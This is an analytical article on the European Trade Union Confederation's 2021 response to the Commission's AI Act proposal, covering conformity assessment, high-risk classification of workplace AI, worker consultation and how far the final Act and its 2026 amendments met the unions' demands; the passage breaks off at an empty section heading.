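# The European Trade Union Confederation's 2021 response to the EU AI Act proposal

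## What did the Commission propose in April 2021, and what did the ETUC publish in reply?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. Within seven weeks the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had written to members of the European Parliament, saying that the draft failed to address the workplace. It wanted a wider high-risk category, a compulsory role for workers' representatives, and checks by outside bodies on AI used in employment. This 2021 position consisted of a web page and a letter, and it built on a resolution the unions had adopted the year before.

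The ETUC represents 45 million members from 94 trade union organisations in 42 European countries, plus ten European trade union federations. Its Executive Committee adopts its formal documents, including resolutions, positions, statements and replies to Commission consultations. A confederal secretary, a member of the ETUC's leadership, takes charge of each draft and puts it to the committee. Isabelle Schömann did this with the draft resolution on algorithmic systems at work, which the ETUC discussed in December 2022 (ETUC, 2022).

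The ETUC is also a European social partner, the EU's term for the organisations of employers and workers that have a treaty right to a say in social legislation. Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges the Commission to consult them twice before it proposes a law on social policy, first on the direction of EU action and then on the content. In 2021 the ETUC answered such consultations on platform work and on workers' exposure to chemicals and asbestos. Article 155 also lets the social partners negotiate their own agreements, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2021 that the Commission need not turn such an agreement into a legislative proposal. Agence Europe's *European social dialogue, trade unions get organised after slap in face* reported the ruling and the unions' dismay. These procedures did not apply to the AI Act, because the Commission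 did not propose it as social policy.

### The White Paper and the ETUC's 2020 resolution

The unions had reason to expect the April 2021 proposal to pay more attention to work than it did. In February 2020 the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document that sketched a future law. It suggested treating an AI system as high-risk if it met two conditions: it operated in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A faulty appointment-scheduling system in a hospital would meet only the first condition.

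Such a test doesn't suit employment well, since employers in every sector hire and supervise people. The White Paper made employment an exception. AI used for recruitment and in "situations impacting workers' rights" would "always" count as high-risk, whatever the sector, because of employment's importance for individuals and existing EU law on equality at work.

Two other passages mattered to the unions. One called the involvement of social partners "a crucial factor" in a human-centred approach to AI at work. The other covered conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The Commission wanted this check to be "objective" and suggested that member states could designate outside organisations, called notified bodies in EU product law, to carry it out.

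None of this was quite a commitment, since the Commission introduced the line about workers' rights "as an illustration" and wrote about notified bodies in the conditional. It was also hearing objections from the other side. World Employment Confederation-Europe, the staffing industry's association, argued in *Deploying AI EU to find right balance to build trust* that the case for classing all AI related to recruitment and workers' rights as high-risk was "insufficiently substantiated and specific".

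Trade unions sent 22 of the about 1,215 responses to the White Paper, and business associations sent 130, according to Holtgrewe, Junte and Glinsner's *Developments in Algorithmic Management from an IR-perspective* (2022). Those figures come from *What rights matter?* (2021), in which Niklas and Dencik studied the submissions and concluded that social rights had a marginal place in the EU's debate on AI. The ETUC's confederal secretary, Thiébaut Weber, had been the only trade unionist among the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the Commission's ethics guidelines in 2019.

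The ETUC set out its own demands in its *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data*, which its Executive Committee adopted on 2 July 2020. It welcomed the "always high-risk" passage and asked the Commission to extend the category to every employed person and to working conditions and career prospects. The ETUC wanted binding rules, through legislation or collective agreements, and was sceptical of codes of conduct and technical standards written by companies with an interest in the outcome.

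Some of its most concrete demands concerned what happens when a system does harm:

- **Liability.** Responsibility should rest with developers, coders, designers and businesses, and never with the AI system itself.
- **Burden of proof.** Normally a worker who claims that an algorithm treated them unlawfully has to prove it, while the employer or the software vendor holds the evidence. The ETUC wanted the burden to lie on the employer.
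- **Source code.** Free access to the code should come before an employer introduces the system. The resolution left open who would read the code and what would become of the vendor's trade secrets. With machine-learning systems, code alone also reveals rather little without the trained model and its data.
- **Audits.** An independent body should audit all algorithm-based decisions that affect workers.

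The ETUC also called for a ban on intrusive surveillance technologies, including facial recognition and chip implants, with narrow exceptions for biometric systems under a law or collective agreement. It argued that a worker's consent to data processing means little when the employer asks for it, so consent should in principle count only when backed by a collective agreement. It wanted automated decisions that could harm workers to be subject to the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows protective action before the science on a risk is settled. As evidence that these problems already existed, it cited the delivery company Deliveroo, which it said had disconnected couriers because of their industrial action, and Amazon, where it said algorithms dismissed workers without a human decision.

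In July 2020, the ETUC still assumed that a general AI law could be adequate, provided it dealt specifically with the workplace. The resolution also stated that it would be the basis for the confederation's contributions to later EU initiatives on AI and data, which gave the ETUC's staff a mandate for that work.

### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), COM(2021) 206, was a proposal for a regulation. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets goals that each state writes into its own law.

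The Commission based its proposal on Articles 16 and 114 of the EU treaty, according to the citations reproduced in the European Parliament and Council's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2024). Article 16 concerns data protection. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national rules so that products and services can circulate freely in the internal market, and it is the usual basis for product safety laws. EU social legislation, by contrast, normally sets minimum standards that a country may exceed. On the day the proposal came out, the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano warned in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) that the regulation could work as a "ceiling" on protection and override stricter national laws, some of which require employers to involve unions before they introduce monitoring technology.

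The draft sorted AI by the risk of its use. The four levels, with examples that come mostly from the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, were:

- **Unacceptable risk:** banned. Examples are social scoring by governments and systems that manipulate people against their free will.
- **High risk:** allowed if the system meets requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security.
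- **Limited risk:** allowed with a duty of disclosure, for instance for deepfakes.
- **Minimal risk:** free to use, with voluntary codes of conduct. Spam filters belong here, as does the vast majority of AI.

The bans had almost no bearing on work. The only one that might have applied covered subliminal techniques likely to cause harm. *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management* (Kelly-Lyth, 2021), a study of what the draft meant for employment, repeats the Commission's example of an inaudible sound in a lorry cabin that pushes the driver to stay on the road for longer than is safe. The high-risk category was the part that mattered to employers and unions.

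Annex III of the proposal listed eight high-risk areas, and point 4 was "employment, workers management and access to self-employment". This point covered recruitment and selection, including advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates in interviews or tests. It also covered decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the Commission justified the high-risk label by the effect such systems can have on people's career prospects and livelihoods. The Commission would be able to add uses within the eight areas later, but it could not add a ninth area by itself.

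The draft did cover AI at work, including the core of algorithmic management. The ETUC's complaint that it "fails to address the workplace dimension" makes more sense given that the draft placed most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. Before selling a productivity-tracking tool, for example, the provider had to set up a risk management process, examine the training data for possible biases, draw up technical documentation and write instructions for use. An employer who bought the tool was only its "user" (the final law says "deployer"). The user had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, make sure that the data it entered were relevant, and keep the automatically generated logs.

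Kelly-Lyth points out that this is nearly the reverse of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which the employer usually carries the main responsibility. The draft gave no role to the workers whom the system would rank or monitor.

For the employment uses in point 4, the provider would also do the conformity assessment itself. The draft required outside checks only in a few other cases, such as certain biometric systems and products that already needed them under existing safety law. The Commission hinted in a recital that external certification might expand after the first phase, but gave no date.

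The proposal offered unions less than the White Paper had. It replaced the open phrase about workers' rights with a fairly long list of named uses, and it dropped the suggestion of independent assessment, at least for employment. As De Stefano noted in the Wolters Kluwer post, it also never specifically mentioned the social partners, whose involvement the White Paper had called "crucial" fourteen months earlier. Its one small gain over a draft leaked earlier in April was that it explicitly covered self-employed and platform workers.

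Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out amendments to a Commission proposal, and it becomes law only when both accept the same text. In Parliament the file went provisionally to the internal market committee, with the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* briefing. Amendments can change a proposal considerably. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021), for instance, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. This was the stage for an organisation that had missed out on formal consultation before the proposal to press for changes.

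### The ETUC's reply and its status

The ETUC's reply exists in two versions. One is a page on its website titled *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence fails to address the workplace dimension*. The page is undated, but it refers to a revision of EU product liability law as still to come "in the second half of the year", so it dates from between late April and the summer of 2021.

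The other is an email that Schömann sent to members of the European Parliament on 7 June 2021, under the subject line *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation*. Its wording is almost the same as the web page's, but it leaves out the page's opening background on the internal market and liability. In the email, Schömann adds that the Commission has let the workplace down "contrary to the expectations from the White Paper process", and closes with an offer to meet. He also writes that the proposal came out "one month ago", when nearly seven weeks had passed, so he may have drafted the text in May.

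Neither version is a resolution, though people sometimes call the web page one. The ETUC's list of documents adopted from January to the end of November 2021 includes positions on the right to disconnect and the Energy Charter Treaty, but no text on AI. The Commission also invited public feedback on its proposal. No ETUC submission has been found, though one may exist.

The difference in status matters less because the 2021 position largely applied the 2020 resolution to a concrete draft. Both versions end with the same six demands, which closely follow the resolution's own summary of its demands, in places word for word. The letter dates these demands to "last October", but the resolution dates from July 2020, and no known source explains the discrepancy. The position is much shorter than the resolution and omits some of its sharpest points. It contains nothing on access to source code or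 the burden of proof, and on liability it notes only that the proposal does not cover the subject.

The 2021 position is easy to confuse with later ETUC texts. The best-known formulation of the unions' complaint, that AI systems for hiring, promotion or dismissal "have to undergo only a self-assessment", comes from the December 2022 resolution, which the ETUC (2023) published the following month. In the 2021 position, the ETUC made much the same criticism without using the term "self-assessment", objecting that the assessments lack neutrality and asking for an authorised third party. The Executive Committee adopted a further AI text, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (ETUC, 2025), in March 2025.

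Academic work has also mixed up the earlier documents. Holtgrewe and colleagues date the 2020 resolution to June instead of July, and they cite it for the criticism that the AI Act ignores the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The resolution discusses that imbalance, but it predates the proposal by more than nine months. The ETUC made that criticism of the Act in its 2021 position.

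## What did the ETUC object to, and what did it want instead?

The ETUC closed with six demands, largely carried over from 2020. It asked for democratic governance of AI, a high-risk label for AI that affects workers' rights and working conditions, human control of AI systems, stronger application of the GDPR at work, a role for social dialogue and collective bargaining, and use of the precautionary principle. These demands are so general that a legislator could have agreed to all of them without changing much in the draft.

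The newer material comes earlier in the text, where the ETUC responds to provisions of the draft such as those on conformity assessment, "sandboxes" for testing AI and a new European board. The ETUC also wanted the regulation to cover workers in the private and public sectors, including online platforms, which the draft already largely did.

### Who checks the system

Under Article 43(2) of the European Commission's proposal, providers of employment AI would assess their own systems before sale, with no outside review required. Annex VI sets out the procedure, called internal control. The provider confirms that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and monitoring) meets the law. It checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the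 documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in a public EU database.

The ETUC objected that such assessments "will not provide the neutrality required" to evaluate what an AI system might do. It wrote that, "at the minimum", an authorised third party must assess the systems in the employment category.

The Commission had already designed a procedure that would do this. Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management and documentation, with full access to the training and testing data. It can demand more tests or run its own, see the source code where necessary, and refuse a certificate. Article 43(6) would let the Commission move employment AI to this procedure later without a new law, and the ETUC was in effect asking it to do so from the start.

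De Stefano made a similar complaint in the Wolters Kluwer post, calling it disappointing that employment AI got weaker protection than the high-risk systems that needed outside assessment by a notified body. The difference was smaller than his complaint suggests, because remote biometric identification was the only stand-alone use subject to outside assessment, and under Article 43(1) even its providers could choose internal control if they had applied the official technical standards.

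The European Commission explained its choice of internal checks in recital 64 and in the memorandum accompanying the draft. It argued that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety, and that the risks of stand-alone AI were different. It added that expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated" and that notified bodies would need time to build capacity. Internal checks combined with strong enforcement after sale could therefore be "an effective and reasonable solution" for an early phase. The Commission also noted that more than half of the White Paper respondents with a view on enforcement preferred this combination, especially business associations. Since unions sent so few of the responses, that majority is weak evidence of what workers wanted.

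Employers liked internal control. BusinessEurope, the ETUC's main counterpart on the employers' side, welcomed the option in its October 2021 position paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, and warned that administrative burdens could discourage investment. World Employment Confederation-Europe, which represents the staffing industry, had raised concerns with the Commission and Parliament about third-party certification in February 2021, before the proposal existed.

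Cost seems to be the weaker of the two arguments. The Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system with an average price of about €170,000, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the price. It didn't specify in the memorandum whether this estimate was for an outside assessment, so it is only a rough guide.

The ETUC did not address the shortage of auditors, which was a more serious problem. But a shortage justifies a delay rather than an open-ended exemption, and few firms will train auditors for checks that no law requires. A deadline in Article 43(6) might have met both concerns, but neither side proposed one in these texts.

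### Which systems count as high-risk

The ETUC wanted "any AI system implemented in the workplace" to count as high-risk, along with the data selected for it. This went further than its 2020 request and its closing demand in 2021, which covers only AI "impacting workers' rights and working conditions". The broader wording would include an email spam filter, for example, which hardly affects anyone's working conditions. The German union confederation DGB chose a test closer to the narrower wording, based on whether a system affects employees, particularly through their personal data.

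Taken literally, the wider version would cover many trivial tools. In Annex I, the Commission defined AI to include statistical approaches and "search and optimization methods" as well as machine learning, so a route planner or a sales forecast might qualify. BusinessEurope considered this definition too broad even for the Commission's shorter high-risk list. It wanted to limit the law to systems with some degree of autonomy and to distinguish between the uses in Annex III by their actual risk.

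The Commission drew its own line in a presentation to member states in September 2021. Gross (2021), in *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, classed these uses as high-risk:

- filtering job applications
- recognising emotions in a job interview
- assisting with annual staff assessments for promotion
- allocating tasks to Uber drivers

The high-risk category did not cover chatbots that answer job seekers' questions, spell checkers for job adverts, or payroll software that doesn't monitor or evaluate staff. Under the ETUC's wording, all three would need risk management, technical documentation and registration if they used AI. The Commission had considered imposing requirements on all AI regardless of risk, but rejected the idea, partly to keep compliance costs down. The ETUC was asking for much the same thing for workplace AI.

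The ETUC answered the charge of overreach by arguing that some applications "may appear to be harmless" but can damage workers' privacy, health or wellbeing, "alone or in combination with other applications". It gave no example, but one might be an office with an AI calendar assistant, a door-access system that flags unusual entries and a tool that summarises chat activity. Although none of these evaluates staff, together they could show a manager which employees have regular medical appointments or keep meeting the union representative.

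This is a good objection to the draft, which classified each system by its intended purpose and had each provider assess its own product. It is a weaker argument for the ETUC's remedy, because labelling the three systems high-risk would lead to three separate assessments, and no assessor would necessarily look at the combination. The people who work in the office are the most likely to notice it.

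### Consultation, employer duties and AI literacy

EU law already gave workers some say in such decisions. *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) sets the general framework for informing and consulting employees. Each member state chooses to apply it either to undertakings with at least 50 employees or to establishments (individual sites) with at least 20.

The employer must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions "likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or in contractual relations". Representatives must get the information in time to study it. They can then give an opinion, meet the employer and obtain a reasoned response. The two sides consult on these decisions "with a view to reaching an agreement", but the employer can go ahead without one. The employer may also require representatives to keep information confidential,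 and in some cases can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business.

The draft AI Act left these duties in place but did nothing to enforce them. An employer could comply with the draft without telling a works council anything. Under the recital on employment, workers should "in principle" not count as users of the system, so the instructions and other information for users would go to the employer.

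The ETUC wanted the existing rights to "be part of the mandatory compliance obligations" whenever an employer integrated AI "in any degree". An employer that skipped consultation would then breach the AI Act as well as national labour law. That wording might also have settled a likely dispute over whether particular software changes work organisation substantially enough to trigger the duty to consult. But the ETUC did not say which authority would enforce the obligation. It also did not ask for lower firm-size thresholds, so workers in many small firms would have gained nothing from this demand.

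De Stefano again raised the danger to stricter national laws in *Artificial intelligence and workers' rights* (2021), written with Antonio Aloisi for Social Europe. Some of those laws let workers' representatives or public bodies veto surveillance technology, and the two feared that a court could treat such procedures as disproportionate obstacles to trade in AI services. They proposed a clause stating that the regulation did not affect present or future labour protection, which is more precise than anything on this point in the ETUC's text.

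The ETUC also wanted to impose duties on employers, including prevention measures and "AI literacy". It used this term to mean that workers should not only know how to operate a program but also understand the role of data and AI, see how a system changes the organisation of their work, and be able to react when it may be causing harm. The draft's transparency rules were instead meant to help the user, here the employer, interpret the system's output. The ETUC did not specify how much training employers would be responsible for or who would provide it.

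### Sandboxes, standards, the AI Board and precaution

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a new product for a limited time under a public authority's supervision. Under draft Article 53, developers could use one before putting an AI system on the market. If significant risks appeared, developers had to reduce them immediately or suspend the test, and they remained liable for harm to others.

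The ETUC wanted no sandboxes for workplace AI but gave no reason. Presumably the worry is that employees can't easily refuse to take part in their employer's experiment. BusinessEurope, by contrast, asked the EU to make the voluntary schemes mandatory so that businesses, particularly small ones, could get access. One drawback of the ETUC's ban is that it would remove supervised testing while developers could still test privately.

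Technical standards affect the whole system of self-assessment because, under Article 40, a provider that follows official European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Whoever writes the standards therefore decides much of what the requirements mean in practice. The ETUC complained of a "democratic deficit" in most national and European standards organisations. It still preferred European standards to simply adopting international ones, which it thought might lack ambition and neglect European values. BusinessEurope recommended aligning with international work.

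The ETUC also feared that standards could undermine collective agreements. For example, a standard might require only that a person review a sample of automated decisions, while a collective agreement requires a person to review every rejection. An employer could then cite the standard to argue that the agreement is too strict.

The Commission proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, which it would chair, made up of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Board could invite outside experts and observers. The ETUC wanted unions to be "part of the governance of the board". It said that consulting them occasionally in an expert group, alongside "a plethora of other organisations", would be a step backwards for workers' existing rights. It also thought the Board lacked the independence to monitor whether AI complied with the EU's Charter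 of Fundamental Rights.

These two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because giving interest groups seats on the Board would not obviously make it more independent. The ETUC didn't say whether employers would get seats too. The Board would only have advised, for instance on standards and guidance, so a seat would not have let unions block a particular product.

The ETUC had long called for the precautionary principle, and now applied it to the draft's method for listing risky uses. The Commission had listed uses whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". It could add another use only if the risk was at least equal to that of the uses already on the list. The ETUC argued that this method can miss the unknown risks of new technologies. UNI Europa (2021), the service workers' federation, said more bluntly that adding a system to the list after it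 has caused harm is too late.

### An illustration: a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a software company sells an employer with 200 staff a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. For this case, the table compares the Commission's draft with and without the ETUC's demands.

| Step | Commission's draft | With the ETUC's demands |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The vendor assesses its own tool and registers it. | A notified body examines the tool and can refuse a certificate. |
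| Before use | The employer receives instructions. The draft does not oblige it to tell staff. | The employer must inform and consult workers' representatives. |
| During use | The employer follows the instructions, monitors the tool and keeps logs. | The employer also has prevention duties and must make sure that workers understand the tool. |
| Rejected applicants | The draft does not oblige anyone to tell them about the ranking. | The ETUC asked for no specific duty to tell them. |
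| Objections | Public authorities can investigate and order changes or withdrawal. | Representatives can also object before use and get a reasoned reply, but have no veto. |

With 200 staff, the employer is above the directive's 50-employee threshold. In a country that uses the 20-employee threshold for establishments, it could still fall outside the directive if, for example, it runs fifteen small shops. Even where the directive applies, the employer might argue that a recruitment tool changes little for existing staff, but the ETUC's wording would make that harder to argue.

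Job applicants have the weakest position under both the Commission's draft and the ETUC's proposals. Draft Article 52 would have required an employer to tell candidates if it used emotion recognition in an interview, but there was no such rule for CV ranking. The GDPR gives people some rights concerning automated decisions, and the ETUC wanted to strengthen its application at work. But the ETUC's proposals for consultation and literacy were about workers and their representatives, and a rejected applicant is usually neither an employee nor represented by the works council.

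Suppose the tool ranks women lower because the vendor trained it on past hiring decisions. A notified body would have a fair chance of finding this before sale. It could inspect the training data, and the vendor's documentation would have to cover accuracy for specific groups and foreseeable sources of discrimination. The vendor could find the same fault in its own assessment, but it would have a commercial reason not to look hard. Outside assessment would weaken that incentive but not remove it, because the vendor would choose the notified body and pay its fees.

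Other harms begin only after the sale. The employer might tell recruiters to read just the top 20 of 400 CVs, or recruiters short of time might stop questioning the ranking. A notified body can check that the instructions warn against this, but it can't monitor how the employer uses the tool. The draft covered some of the more drastic changes in use. Under Article 28, an employer that used the tool to choose people for redundancy instead would change its intended purpose and so become a provider, with a provider's duties. Setting a harsh cut-off would probably not count as such a change.

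The ETUC recognised that risks "may vary depending on the use of a given application", and it recommended combining checks before sale with enforcement afterwards. For harms of this kind, consultation is the more useful of its two main demands, because representatives can ask about the cut-off before the employer sets it and can see what happens later. The independent audits it had demanded in 2020 would have directly covered the employer's use of the tool, but it did not repeat that demand in 2021.

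## How much of what the ETUC asked for is in the AI Act?

The AI Act contains a fairly small part of what the ETUC asked for. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Employers must tell workers about high-risk AI before using it, but the Act does not oblige them to consult anyone. Vendors still assess their own employment AI. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027.

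The table compares the 2021 demands with the Act as it now stands.

| ETUC demand in 2021 | Rule in the amended Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assesses employment AI. | The provider assesses its own system (Article 43(2)). The Commission may change this later (Article 43(6)). | Not met |
| All workplace AI counts as high-risk. | Annex III, point 4 lists particular uses, and Article 6(3) exempts some minor tools. | Partly met |
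| Information, consultation and participation become compliance duties. | Employers must inform workers and their representatives about high-risk systems (Article 26(7)). | Partly met |
| Standards do not undermine collective agreements. | The Act does not stand in the way of laws or collective agreements that favour workers more (Article 2(11)). | Met |
| Employers have duties of their own, including AI literacy. | Employers must monitor high-risk systems and keep logs (Article 26), and support AI literacy (Article 4). | Partly met |
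| Humans remain in control. | High-risk systems need human oversight (Articles 14 and 26(2)). | Partly met |
| The GDPR applies more strongly at work. | The Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged (Article 2(7)). | Not met |
| Workplace AI stays out of regulatory sandboxes. | Sandboxes are open to it (Article 57). | Not met |
| Unions share in governing the AI Board. | The Board consists of member states' representatives. Unions can join a separate advisory forum (Article 67). | Not met |
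| The precautionary principle applies to uncertain risks. | The Commission may add a use only if its risk at least equals that of uses already listed (Article 7). | Not met |

The AI Act's high-risk category covers much less than the ETUC's broader wording asked for, but it comes close to the narrower wording in the ETUC's closing demands.

The advisory forum brings unions together with industry, academics and civil society groups, roughly the arrangement the ETUC had already rejected. The Act also lets developers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside sandboxes, normally with the participants' informed consent. The ETUC had argued in 2020 that consent means little when an employer asks for it.

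### Outside checks and the high-risk list

The final Act keeps the draft's rule that providers of employment AI assess their own systems' compliance ("internal control"), according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission can still require outside assessment later, with no deadline for deciding, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

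That capacity may be slow to appear. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a list of the types of AI for which a notified body can seek designation. The only Annex III uses on the list are biometric. The Commission can extend the list, but until it does, no auditor can be designated to check hiring tools.

Lawmakers widened the employment uses in Annex III, point 4 to include decisions about the terms of a working relationship. They also narrowed the task-allocation use to systems that assign tasks based on a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics. Both changes appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives a ride-hailing platform that adjusts drivers' pay according to passenger ratings as an example of a high-risk system. A dispatch system that only sends the nearest driver probably isn't high-risk.

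Article 6(3) adds an exemption that was not in the 2021 draft. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include scheduling interviews and checking an applicant's bar membership against an official register.

The provider decides whether its product qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk rules, a step that the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) call "self-assessment". The provider may therefore judge both whether the rules apply to its product and whether the product meets them. If it claims the exemption, it must document its assessment and register the system. The Digital Omnibus removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the registration entry, but authorities can still request the full assessment.

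In its press release *AI* of 14 June 2023, the ETUC attacked Parliament's version of the "significant risk" test. It predicted that providers would admit to risks for workers but classify them as non-significant.

The final text limits that danger because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, including their performance at work, so a tool that scores applicants or staff remains high-risk. The ETUC's concern about combinations of harmless-looking tools is still unanswered. The Commission places a desk-booking system outside point 4, and the Act has no procedure for assessing it together with, for example, door-access records.

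### Informing and consulting

Suppose an employer plans to score warehouse staff on how fast they pick items. It informs them by telling them that the system will apply to them. Consulting them also requires the employer to hear and answer their representatives' views while it can still change the plan. The representatives might ask for lower targets for pregnant workers, or for the score not to affect pay. The employer could refuse, but it would have to answer before switching the system on.

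Article 26(7), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, only requires the employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. It sets no notice period, so an email the evening before might be enough unless national law requires more. It also doesn't require the employer to explain how the system scores people or what depends on the score.

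The timing of consultation matters in practice. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) report on a survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives at eight British call centres, where AI "sentiment analysis" rates recorded calls. The representatives said the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40 per cent. In many cases, employers consulted only after they had decided to adopt the technology, which left workers little chance to influence its effects on pay or discipline. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but a duty only to inform workers would not prevent such late consultation in the EU.

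Existing consultation rights continue alongside the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms this for Directive 2002/14/EC and presents the new duty to inform workers as a way to reach those who do not meet the conditions of other laws. A firm with ten employees must therefore inform them about a high-risk system, even though the firm is too small for the directive to apply. On this point the Act goes further than the ETUC asked.

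Employers can also be fined for breaching the new duty. Fines for most breaches by operators, a term that includes employers, can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But an employer that informs its staff but skips a required consultation still breaches only labour law, as under the 2021 draft.

### What Parliament wanted in 2023

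Most of the new worker provisions come from the position the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, which included AI literacy, the right to an explanation and a ban on emotion recognition at work. In a press release that day, the ETUC welcomed three other improvements: a duty to consult workers and unions, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and an "opening clause" for stricter national laws.

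Parliament wanted to require employers to consult workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, with the aim of reaching an agreement, and to inform the affected employees. Only the duty to inform remained after the negotiations with the Council. industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, had also welcomed the consultation duty, but thought the Act would fall short even if Parliament defended all its improvements.

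The rights assessment became much narrower. The European Commission's *Recital 96* explains that Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other users, such as banks and insurers. A public hospital that uses AI to evaluate nurses must carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it to evaluate cashiers does not have to.

The opening clause became Article 2(11). The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, still lets the EU and its member states keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI, and it also protects more favourable collective agreements. This largely addresses De Stefano and Aloisi's fear, expressed in Social Europe, that the Act would cap labour protection.

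A country can therefore continue to require a works council's agreement before an employer introduces monitoring software. The clause is a less secure basis for making vendors get outside certification before they sell a hiring tool, because it refers to employers' use of AI.

This doesn't prove that the ETUC caused the changes. It had lobbied members of Parliament since June 2021, and Parliament's consultation duty resembled the ETUC's demand. But other unions and labour lawyers also pressed for changes, and the clause that De Stefano and Aloisi proposed is closer to Article 2(11) than anything in the ETUC's 2021 text. Human oversight and the high-risk label for hiring tools were already in the Commission's draft. Better evidence would be an amendment in the ETUC's own words, or a negotiator's account of why Parliament adopted it. In its press release, the ETUC provides neither and credits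 "progressive forces" in Parliament.

### Protections the ETUC had not asked for

Article 5(1)(f), one of the Act's strictest rules for employers, was not among the ETUC's 2021 demands. It bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus left it in place.

The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Managers and software developers told the British call-centre workers that sentiment analysis covered only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives suspected that it also analysed tone. In the EU, whether such a tool is legal could depend on whether it analyses tone.

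The AI Act also gives job applicants more than the ETUC's proposals would have. Article 26(11) requires employers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that significantly affect them, and Article 85 lets them complain to a public authority. A rejected applicant could learn that a tool had ranked their CV and ask what part the ranking played in the decision.

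### The Digital Omnibus

Many of these rights have yet to take effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presented its changes to the Act as a simplification, and the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The high-risk rules for employment AI and the other uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. The delay includes Article 26, so employers have no duty under the AI Act to inform workers until then. Article 86 is not postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect before then.

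Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that companies would face much higher costs if the rules applied anyway. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 8 of the 27 member states had designated their authorities by March 2026. These are reasonable grounds for postponing the technical requirements, but weaker grounds for postponing Article 26(7), since an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell its staff about a system. The employer does need to know which systems are high-risk, but guidelines could settle that.

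Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer, because Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly. If the vendor sold even one copy before that date, later copies of the same model are exempt too.

The exemption refers to "operators", so it seems to cover employers as well as vendors. A company that buys an unchanged CV-ranking tool in 2029 might have no duty under Article 26(7) to tell anyone about it. Vendors often update their software, which may limit the exemption's effect, but that depends largely on what counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

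The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025. Article 4 originally required employers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Employers must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level. The European Union justified the change in the recitals by citing the burden on smaller companies, and required the Commission and member states to help with training and examples.

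ActuIA reports that the ETUC and industriAll Europe criticised the change, and that the ETUC saw it as a threat to the Act's few references to the workplace. The original duty already required only an effort, so the legal difference may be modest, but an authority will now find it harder to object to a token training course.

Another change lets employers process sensitive personal data, which under the GDPR include data on health and trade union membership, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias in a high-risk system. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. This could help an employer discover that a tool disadvantages disabled staff, but it also gives employers a new reason to handle information that many workers would rather keep from them.

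### The dispute over machinery

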